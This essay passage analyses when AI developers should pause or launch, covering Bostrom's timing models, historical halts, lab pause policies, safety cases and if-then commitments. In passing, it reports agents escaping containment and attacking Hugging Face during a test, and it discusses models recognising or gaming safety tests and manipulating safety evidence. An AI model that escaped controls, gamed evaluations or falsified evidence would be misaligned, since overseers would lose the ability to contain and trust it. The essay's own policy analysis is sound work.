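*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the long life afterwards, multiplied by the chance of still being alive at the launch and the chance that it goes well. Finding the maximum gives the level of risk at which developers should stop waiting:

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

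With 10% progress a year, the risk threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. A system that starts with a 50% risk takes 9.4 years to reach it. After that, another year of delay would lose more lives to ordinary causes than it would save by making the launch safer.

Faster progress shortens the wait because researchers reduce the risk sooner. If they remove half of the remaining risk each year, developers should wait 3.9 years and launch at a risk of 3.4%. But very slow progress can also shorten the wait. If research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, developers should launch immediately, with a 50% chance of killing everyone, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the reduction in risk. The longest waits occur when progress is slow and the starting risk is very high. With a starting risk of 95% and a 1% reduction each year, the formula gives a wait of 31.4 years (the published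 table has 14.3, a misprint that a reader spotted).

### What people want from a longer life

Bostrom then adjusts the model to reflect that many people care less about benefits the further off they are. If they discount the future by 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, so the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to 44%.

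Life after superintelligence might also be better, which makes the prize larger still. But even if the prize were infinite, developers should wait as long as research was improving people's chance of reaching it faster than death and discounting were reducing its value.

Finally, extra years may matter less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom models this with a standard formula from health economics, which makes the decision maker more cautious.

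The table shows the best wait for a system with a starting risk of 50%. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the model | 1% progress a year | 10% progress a year | 50% progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Discount the future by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
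| Extra years matter less and less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The best wait barely depends on what people value when research is fast, but when research is slow, it moves from zero to 29 years and back again as those values change. Some of the longest waits effectively mean never launching for the people whose interests the model counts. With discounting alone, a starting risk of 80% and progress of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 612 years, and at the model's ordinary death rate, fewer than one in a million of those people would live to see the launch.

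Bostrom also argues, without calculating the effect, that giving priority to people who are worse off, as many ethicists do, shortens the wait. Those who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later one. He rejects the opposing view that a person who has reached about seventy has already had a full life and gains little from more. His reason is that people may dislike the illness and loneliness of old age rather than the extra years. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

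### Fast to the capability, slow to deploy

In the models so far, research is equally productive throughout. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have the system but have not yet deployed it. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems, and they don't know which design will succeed. Once the system exists, they can examine it directly, run it under restrictions, look for failures while raising its abilities slowly, and use those abilities in the research. He calls the resulting gain a "safety windfall". The gain shrinks as researchers solve the easier problems.

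In one scenario, developers have the system today, and research removes the remaining risk at these annual rates:

- 70% for the first 0.3 years
- 25% for the next year
- 5% for the next five years
- 2% from then on

A starting risk of 50% falls to about 35% in less than four months and to 26% after 1.3 years, when Bostrom finds that developers should launch. He assumes that progress drops to 5% a year at exactly that point, so the schedule he chose largely determines the length of the pause.

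Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and the same schedule explains why he favours speed before the system exists. Suppose the system is five years away, and research will remove 5% of the risk each year until it arrives. Developers who wait those five years and then pause for 1.3 years will launch at a risk of about 20%. If they had the system now, they would launch after 1.3 years at a risk of 26%. The average person's chance of living until the launch and surviving it is 68% in the slower case and 72% in the faster one. The extra research makes the launch safer, but more people die before it happens.

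This resembles Amodei's argument that a pause is worth more when researchers have better models to study. But in Bostrom's calculations, the system itself becomes dangerous only when developers launch it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a system can do damage while its developers are still studying it. Bostrom raises the ordinary death rate to allow for a more dangerous world after developers gain the capability. Doubling that rate shortens the best pause from 6.3 years to 2.6 for a system with an 80% starting risk.

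*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats this exposure more directly. A pause stops the hazards of building something stronger, but people remain exposed to existing systems. If the monthly risk from those systems is *w*, and research reduces it at a monthly rate *m*, a pause of *δ* months adds a risk of *w*(1 − *e*^(−*mδ*))/*m*. Learning during a pause therefore also makes the pause itself safer. With *w* at 0.1% and *m* at 5%, a year's pause adds about 0.9%, compared with 1.2% if research doesn't reduce the risk.

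Timing such a pause would be hard. Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 445* that critics might compare Bostrom's advice to telling someone to catch a falling knife, since moving too early or too late is harmful. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to time the pause. The pause in the example would also last longer than any company's current lead, which Bostrom puts at a few months.

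He offers a partial answer by adding safety tests. In this version, developers don't know how risky their system is and consider seven risk levels from 1% to 99% equally likely. They test the system each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan then depends on the test results. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, with faster progress in later years, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, while the average risk rises slightly. The model doesn't account for the possibility that a dangerous system could recognise the tests and pass them anyway.

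### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any policy, partly because nobody can simply choose a launch date. He lists many ways in which a real pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse:

- *It comes too early.* People conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have helped.
- *It produces the wrong rules.* Companies spend their effort on paperwork that does little to reduce the danger.
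- *It moves the work.* Development continues in secret or in less cooperative countries.
- *It exempts national security.* Armed forces take over more of the research, with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses.
- *It needs strong enforcement.* Governments build a system of control that outlasts its purpose.

He also shares the fears that stored computing power will cause a sudden jump and that a temporary halt will become permanent. He suggests a halt could become permanent if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because waiting would always suit them, and by the time they grew old, others in the same position would have replaced them.

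If the risk falls as predicted, each year of waiting shortens the remaining wait by a year. One reader thought that anyone who repeated the model's calculation each year would get the same answer and never launch, but that would be true only if research made no progress.

Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead for safety work, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should. An international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, although it could prevent some of the problems of national bans, such as military exemptions. He thinks a rule allowing development once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that legislators would struggle to write precise standards.

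### Counting people who do not exist yet

The restriction to people now alive has drawn the most criticism. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds it strange because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He calls the restriction a "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom disown the conclusions even though policymakers may act on them. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent, and he would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble.

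Bostrom answered similar objections in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The researcher Jan Kulveit argued that people now alive want other things besides long and pleasant lives, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a longer wait, but said that concern for ageing parents favours a shorter one. He accepted that the wish for humanity to survive needed a separate analysis. He said the person-affecting view might form part of a more complex view and was worth studying separately, but did not claim it was correct.

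Oliver Habryka replied that it made no sense to treat such a view as a possible guide for society. Bostrom thought governments came closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, because they spend far more on current services than on preventing distant harms. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

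Habryka's distinction greatly affects the result. Another reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%, and these people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

Counting only the survival of humanity changes the answer even more. Bostrom cites his own 2003 finding that very long delays could be justified on a view that counts future people, and a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the risk of launching against the background risk of extinction. Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. This replaces the 2.5% chance that a person will die, so each year of waiting costs much less. Developers should then wait until the risk from a launch falls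 to 0.001/(0.001 + *r*). For a system with a starting risk of 50%, the results are:

- *With 10% progress a year*, they should wait about 38 years, compared with 9.4 when only the life expectancy of people now alive counts.
- *With 1% progress a year*, they should wait about 170 years, compared with launching at once.

People could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree by more than a century about when to launch it.

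A reader in the same discussion objected to the 97% figure. Bostrom says in a footnote that the chance of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. The reader pointed out that, under the simplest model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people to give the rest slightly more than 1,400 years of life, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from letting technology advance. His reply is fair, but it means that the most striking number in the paper is of little use in deciding what anyone should do.

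### Whether the benefits would arrive

Bostrom told critics that he chose the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. Other readers doubted that everyone would share the benefit. If only 1% of people gained access to the new medicine and the rest still had 40 years to live, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 53.6 years, and the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 25%.

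The paper also considers that people might live much longer without superintelligence. If medicine cut the death rate to the same low level as soon as developers had the capability, the best pause for a system with an 80% starting risk would rise from 6.3 years to 18. A reader complained that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that better medicine for ageing would justify a longer wait, but that progress had been slow. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considered another reason to pause late.

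The models also assume that a failed launch kills people, and they leave out outcomes worse than death. One critic feared that powerful people might align superintelligence with themselves and use it to dominate everyone else permanently. Including even a small chance of such oppression could considerably lower the acceptable risk.

### Guessing how fast safety improves

Nobody has measured what share of catastrophic risk a year of safety research removes. Bostrom sensibly advises readers not to dwell on particular numbers, because he means the models to illustrate general patterns. But whether to wait at all depends on this rate. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50%, launching at once is best if research removes less than about 2.3% of the remaining risk each year. At 3%, it is best to wait more than four years.

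A recalculation shows what happens if developers misjudge how fast research reduces the risk. Suppose they believe that research removes 10% of the risk a year and so plan to wait 9.4 years. Launching at once would give people an average of 0.5 × 1,400 = 700 years of life.

- If they are right, the risk falls to 18.6%, and waiting gives people about 910 years on average.
- If research removes only 2% a year, the risk is still 41% at launch, and waiting gives them about 660 years, which is worse than launching at once.

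Waiting gains about 210 years if the higher rate is correct and loses about 40 if the lower one is. Developers who don't know which is correct should therefore wait if they think the higher rate has more than about a one in six chance of being right. They could reduce the possible loss by launching early if progress proved slow, but they would need to be able to tell how much the risk had fallen.

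## What the cases share, and rules for deciding when to stop waiting

People who wait need a way to tell whether waiting is working, and in many of the cases so far they had none. The table compares the cases on the five questions from the first section.

| Case | What people had to know | Who judged | Did waiting supply it? | Who paid | If nobody met the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | The hazards, or a way to contain them | Biologists, then their main US funder | Containment yes, hazards barely | Biologists | A meeting was due within months |
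| EU halt on modified crops | Never agreed | Member governments | No | Companies with pending applications | The halt went on |
| Golden Rice, 2024 | "Proof of safety" | A Philippine court | The court named no study | Children short of vitamin A (how many is disputed) | Growing stays banned |
| US approval of medicines | Safety and benefit, not mechanism | The FDA | Yes, through trials | Patients and companies | The drug stays off the market |
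| MIRI's theory programme | Why a system would behave well | MIRI's researchers | A few results | Its researchers, since developers did not wait | MIRI sought a worldwide halt |
| The 2023 letter | That effects would be good and risks manageable | Developers and outside experts | Nobody paused | Nobody | Unclear |
| The 2025 statement | That superintelligence would be safe and controllable | Scientists and the public | Not tried | Those who would have benefited | The ban continues |
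| Interpretability before release | That a model hides no dangerous tendency | The developer | In part, but newer models are harder to monitor | Users of the delayed model | Not settled |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Whether a model was dangerous and its safeguards adequate | Anthropic | In part | Anthropic, if rivals went on | A pause, until Anthropic dropped the promise |
| OpenAI's 2026 halts | That it had enough extra safeguards | OpenAI | Yes for containment, little for the models' behaviour | OpenAI | No limit set |
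| Pachocki's common limits | A monitoring milestone, still undefined | Developers | Not tried | The leading developer | Not settled |
| US controls on Fable and Mythos | Never published | The Commerce Department | Yes, within weeks | Anthropic and its users | No review date |
| Veto of SB 1047 | Evidence of serious harm | California's governor | Little, because the veto also blocked reporting rules | The public, if the danger was real | No law |
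| EU rules for high-risk AI | Standards for complying | EU legislators | Not yet | People the rules protect | The rules start on fixed dates |
| Bostrom's calculation | How far research has cut the risk | Whoever controls the launch | Assumed | People who die during the wait | Launch once waiting costs more than it saves |

### Which waits ended

Six of these episodes included an actual halt, counting OpenAI's two halts separately and leaving out the standing rules for medicines. Four ended within about seven months: the halt on recombinant DNA, both of OpenAI's, and the US controls on Anthropic's models. The European halt on crops lasted about five years, and the Philippine court's order had no end date.

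In the four short halts, people went back to work once they had contained the danger or thought they had, and nobody had to explain how anything worked. A few people could make that decision, and most of them wanted the work to resume. In Europe, a group of governments could block approvals without suffering many of the consequences. The Philippine court set no clear test, and the children who might have eaten the rice had no part in the decision.

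A judge who wants to resume may also resume too soon. OpenAI ended its first halt before its containment was good enough, and an agent escaped again in September. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the second restart to 1 October, after 11 days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company announced it on 23 October. The new barriers may well be sound, but outsiders seem to have learned of the restart three weeks after it happened, too late to object beforehand.

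Six halts are too few to show which feature mattered. The short halts were also narrow, and a halt on a few experiments or one company's models is easier to lift than one on a whole class of products. The sample also probably underrepresents waits that never ended, because projects that people quietly abandoned leave few records.

### How long to wait without an answer

In the example from the first section, an action yields 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 500 with probability 0.1, so acting without further information has an expected value of 40. Waiting one period reduces the payoff by 10 and reveals the action's outcome with probability *q*. Waiting is better than acting if *q* exceeds 0.2. If *q* is known and constant, the same comparison holds in every later period, so someone who was right to wait once is right to keep waiting.

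In practice people rarely know *q*. Suppose they begin with no idea and treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which makes their first estimate 1/2. A high *q* would probably have produced an answer early, so each fruitless period makes low values more likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and weighting every value of *q* by that chance gives a new estimate of

1/(*n* + 2)

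The estimate falls to 1/3 after one fruitless period, 1/4 after two and 1/5 after three. The last equals the break-even value of 0.2, so the decision maker should then stop waiting and act. Looking further ahead doesn't change the answer, because more failures can only lower the estimate.

At the start, this plan has a 75% chance of revealing the truth within three periods and is worth about 59, compared with 40 for acting at once. Committing to wait as long as it takes is far worse. The chance of still waiting after *n* periods is 1/(*n* + 1). Those chances (1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on) add up without limit, so the average wait and the average loss from waiting are both infinite.

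If researchers wait and learn nothing, that is therefore evidence that they will learn little by waiting longer. MIRI drew roughly this conclusion in 2020, when its leaders lost hope in their main line of research. But if a drug trial is due to report in its third year, a lack of results in the first year is not a bad sign. Earlier failures are also weaker evidence about *q* if researchers have since adopted a new method or got a better model to study. This is Amodei's reason for thinking that researchers would learn more from a pause now than in 2023. Prior evidence matters too, because it makes the estimate fall more slowly. Someone who had already seen four similar waits succeed and four fail would also start at 1/2, but would need 15 fruitless periods to reach 0.2.

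The size of the possible loss affects how the wait should end. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 500, acting blind is worth 90 − 100 = −10, so dropping the project is the better fallback and the break-even value of *q* is 1/9, as it was for a loss of 2,000. The estimate falls to 1/9 after seven fruitless periods, and the decision maker should then abandon the project. Two people who agree that a wait has failed can therefore still differ on whether to launch or abandon the project, because they disagree about how bad the loss could be.

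A rival shortens some waits more than others. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each period that a rival gets there first and leaves nothing to gain. With a loss of 500, *q* must now exceed about 0.31, and the decision maker should act after two fruitless periods instead of three. With a loss of 1,000, they should still wait seven periods before dropping the project. This assumes that the rival can take the gain but can't cause the loss. If a careless rival could also cause the loss, dropping the project would no longer guarantee an outcome of zero.

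### A test, a judge and a date

The simplest way to avoid indefinite delay is to set a checkable condition and name who will check it. In 1976, NIH set such a condition for its weakened bacteria, since a scientist could count how many survived.

Proposals for AI often name a judge but no test. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024), a forum post, proposes letting the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries decide when AI comes too close to escaping human control. A commenter objected that this leaves the crucial details for the institutes to work out later. The objection is fair, but a competent judge without a test is still better than having neither, as in the EU's halt on crops, because the judge can write a test.

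Judges also need to be independent. Anthropic requires that outside reviewers of its risk reports have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone who works there. It also wants to avoid reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on companies like itself. These requirements are sensible, but such reviewers, like METR, can't stop a release.

A checkable condition fails when people meet it without removing the danger. A model may detect a test and behave well only during the test, or a developer may train the model until it passes. A judge in one country also has no power over rival companies in another. Anthropic recommends that governments agree on standards of evidence, so that developers don't gain by moving to wherever the standards are lowest.

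An expiry date limits the damage if the condition proves impossible to meet. People can use the stopping calculation to set a rough date, by deciding at the start how many fruitless periods they will accept. They also need to say what happens on that date. In the example, they should act by default if the possible loss is 500 and drop the project if it is 1,000.

A rule for deciding when to stop waiting should state its default, because an unstated default usually means that things stay as they are. The economist Charles Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, points out that institutions often privilege the status quo, and that this can prevent a society from learning whether an innovation is any good. Under such a default, an innovation is banned because people haven't learned enough about it, and the ban keeps them from learning more.

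The EU's new dates for its high-risk AI requirements fit this rule well. The requirements take effect on those dates whether or not the standards are ready, so companies and regulators know the default. Dates usually fail because people extend them, as legislators have already done once with these requirements, but a date can also arrive before anybody has learned anything.

An expiry date limits how much a company can lose to its rivals by pausing, which makes a pause easier to begin. Irving's proposal for a trial pause relies on this. But if the company announces the date in advance, its rivals know how long they have to catch up.

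### Reversible steps first

A third rule is to take reversible steps first and put off irreversible ones. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) applies a version of this rule to safety practices themselves. He argues that companies should release early versions of their risk management and improve them through use, as they do with products. The FDA's restricted approval of thalidomide in 1998 also fits the rule, because the agency could have withdrawn the approval.

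The rule fails when a step only looks reversible. OpenAI could switch off its cybersecurity test in July, but by then its agents had broken into another company's systems. Several reversible steps can also add up to a permanent change, as people come to depend on a technology. And competitors keep what they learned from a model even after its developer withdraws it.

### When better learning favours acting sooner

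The case for keeping options open seems to get stronger as the prospects of learning improve. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved this for an all-or-nothing choice that nobody can reverse. Better knowledge tomorrow makes waiting more valuable but doesn't change the value of committing today, because people who have committed can no longer use what they learn. Better prospects of learning can therefore change the right choice from committing to waiting, but never from waiting to committing.

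Epstein found the same for a planner who can turn farmland into highways but can't undo the change. The more the planner expects to learn about the value of farms and roads, the less land they should pave at first.

For other choices of degree, the prospect of better information can be a reason to do either less or more now. In another of Epstein's models, a firm must order machines before it knows the price of its product, but it can wait for a better forecast before hiring workers. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of a better forecast is a reason to order fewer machines and adjust later through hiring. But if workers can do little without machines, it is a reason to order more of them. Otherwise the firm might learn that the price will be high and have too few machines to take advantage of it.

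Expecting to learn more can also either raise or lower saving. Someone who spends money today can't spend it tomorrow, so a saver who expects to learn more has a reason to hold money back. But better knowledge also improves the saver's prospects, which is a reason to spend more now. Which effect is stronger depends on the saver's relative risk aversion, a measure of how much they dislike gambling a given share of what they have.

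Suppose a person has 100 to spend over three periods. Money saved in the first period keeps its value, but money saved in the second either quadruples or shrinks to a quarter, with equal odds. The table shows how much the person should save in the first period.

| Relative risk aversion | If they learn the outcome only at the end | If they learn it before the second period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
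| 2 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

Better information leads a person to hold back more if their risk aversion is below 1, and less if it is above 1. At exactly 1, it makes no difference.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) applied this kind of analysis to a product that may turn out to be toxic. They found that people who expect scientists to learn more about the harm should use less of the product now only if their *prudence*, meaning how strongly uncertainty makes them set something aside, is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. For preferences like the saver's, this means a relative risk aversion below 1. Gollier and colleagues call the conditions restrictive but plausible. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the usual advice to stay flexible holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails for people who are reluctant to shift consumption from one period to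 another, such as the more risk-averse saver in the table.

If researchers are likely to learn something important soon, the all-or-nothing result supports delaying an AI launch that nobody could reverse. How fast to develop AI is a choice of degree, so the prospect of better research does not by itself show whether developers should go faster or slower today.

Bostrom would have developers reach superintelligence quickly so that they can study it before launching it, much as the firm buys machines so that it can use the forecast. But a powerful model may be dangerous before its launch, whereas an idle machine harms nobody. Trained inspectors, monitoring tools and reporting rules are more like the firm's machines. They cost little if they turn out to be unnecessary, and without them people might learn of a danger and be unable to respond.

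### A safety case in place of an explanation

A safety case lets people stop waiting before they can explain a system, provided that they can show its risk is acceptably low. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), it has four components, and a case for an offline training environment like OpenAI's might run as follows:

- *Objective:* no agent reaches an outside system during training.
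- *Argument:* the machines have no connection to the internet, and a monitor stops any agent that tries to make one.
- *Evidence:* the company's strongest models tried to break out and failed.
- *Scope:* this model, with these tools, in this environment.

Developers can choose whatever methods suit their system, and writing the safety argument down helps outsiders find its gaps. A safety case for one model doesn't automatically apply to a stronger one. For systems with much more dangerous abilities, developers could argue either that their safeguards work or that the system won't use those abilities to cause a catastrophe. The second argument requires understanding the model much better.

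The example shows how a limit on the possible loss can justify acting without first finding out whether the action is safe. If a safety case established that the loss could be no more than 100 instead of 500, acting at once would be worth 90 − 10 = 80. Learning the truth first would add only 10, which is what a period of waiting costs, so waiting would gain nothing even if it were certain to reveal the truth.

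But the bound has to be reliable. If there is a one in four chance that the bound is wrong and the loss would still be 500, the expected loss from a dangerous action rises to 200. Acting is then worth 70, and waiting is again worthwhile if *q* exceeds one half.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) accepts that safety cases have been valuable for thinking about deployment risks, but argues that they need firmer foundations and must cover a system's whole life. The Hugging Face attack supports the second point, because a safety case that began on release day would not have covered the attack.

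Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, because it found lists of required controls too rigid for future models. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as strong. It also warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety case, people will have to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. A bound that depends on evidence from the model under review could fail when it is most needed.

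Rivals affect what developers have to prove in the case. Anthropic wants developers to protect their models against the strongest likely thieves who are not subject to a credible safety regime. The case would be easier to make if rival companies or governments joined such a regime, because developers would no longer need to treat them as threats, and harder if a rival were careless.

### Conditional commitments

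The rules above apply after someone has decided to wait. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes that companies decide in advance when to start waiting, by committing to safeguards that apply if their models gain dangerous abilities, as Anthropic did in its 2023 policy.

In his example, the trigger is a model that could advise a malicious person with no special expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests a threshold of more than 10% for someone with perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer could then offer the model only in settings where determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and would have to store it securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't do both should not even keep the model.

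People who expect the danger soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can both accept this kind of commitment, because the doubters expect it to require little more than testing. It also gives engineers a list of what to build and by when.

The trigger is hard to detect. The ideal experiment, which nobody should run, would have novices try to make a real weapon with and without the model. Developers therefore rely on easier tests and leave a safety margin. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out the ability completely. He also thinks the method suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

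Anthropic's policy had both a success and a failure. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits it with making the company build much stronger defences against people who try to get help with biological and chemical weapons. Many teams had to contribute, and he doubts they would have without the commitment, although he isn't sure it was worth all the effort. But he saw no plausible way to meet the policy's requirements for later models within about two years without pausing or slowing down drastically, and he thought they were harming the company's risk assessments.

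He concludes that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He is not a neutral observer, since he advised Anthropic on the policy and is married to its president. His conclusion is plausible if the goal is to get a company to do useful work, but it gives up part of the original purpose, because a company will never have to wait for a condition it can always meet in time. Waiting may matter most when nobody yet knows how to meet the condition.

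A critic replying to Karnofsky argued that the old policy would have led to a pause only if Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because otherwise they could change the policy. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers a similar problem, using a hypothetical commitment from 2020 to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since met that condition, and development has continued. The paper argues that companies should keep the promises they would have made then. Some triggers from 2020 would have been badly chosen, and people should be free to correct them. But they should have to say what they have learned that makes the old trigger wrong, since growing used to the behaviour is not a reason to change the trigger.

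Competition makes this rule especially hard to keep. In 2024, Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that would release a company from its commitment if a rival without one came close to building more capable models. He hoped this was not imminent, but 17 months later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, largely because of competition. Karnofsky adds that the leader in a race is often the most credible party to propose a draw, so a company that stops alone may lose influence over whether the others stop. This gives the leader a reason to propose a shared commitment while it still leads, and not only to keep its own options open.

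### Spreading the choice when nobody knows the odds

When nobody can give a credible probability of harm, Manski suggests in *Adaptive partial policy innovation* that decision makers should ask how much of the new option to adopt, instead of treating the choice as yes or no. He uses *minimax regret*, a rule that picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice they could have made with full knowledge.

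Suppose a government can adopt any share *s* of the action in the example. It does not know whether the action is safe.

- If the action is safe, the government misses out on 100(1 − *s*).
- If the action is dangerous, it loses 500*s*.

The two regrets are equal when *s* is 1/6, and the largest regret is then about 83. Dropping the action entirely risks a regret of 100, and adopting it everywhere risks 500. If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 500, the best share falls to 1/11. The calculation does not use the 10% probability of danger.

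Manski finds that the best share lies between nothing and everything unless fixed costs are large or there are ethical objections to dividing people up. In what he calls adaptive diversification, the government also learns from the partial adoption and adjusts the share in the next period. This approach would suit a modified crop, since farmers could plant it in a few regions first. It would also suit an AI model whose main danger is misuse by individual users. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos to a few security partners.

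What people learn this way depends on who gets the new option. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) criticises research that measures a treatment's effects only in the groups that happened to receive it, because policymakers care about a wider population. Releasing a model to trusted security partners may reveal a lot about how useful it is to defenders, but very little about what attackers would do with it.

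The method fails when launching in a smaller share of the world does not reduce the harm. If one superintelligent system could kill everyone, launching it in a sixth of the world would be as dangerous as launching it everywhere. The largest regret is then 500 for any share above zero and 100 for not launching, so the minimax regret choice is not to launch. That would be the choice even if the chance of that disaster were one in a million, because the method does not use probabilities.

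The presence of a rival can reverse that answer. Suppose that, if the developer's own system would have been safe, holding it back might let a careless rival cause a loss of 500. The largest regret from holding back is then 600, the 100 forgone plus the 500 lost, while the largest regret from launching is still 500, so the rule favours launching. Because the rule ignores how likely each outcome is, its answer depends heavily on which outcomes people treat as possible, and developers and their critics already disagree about that.
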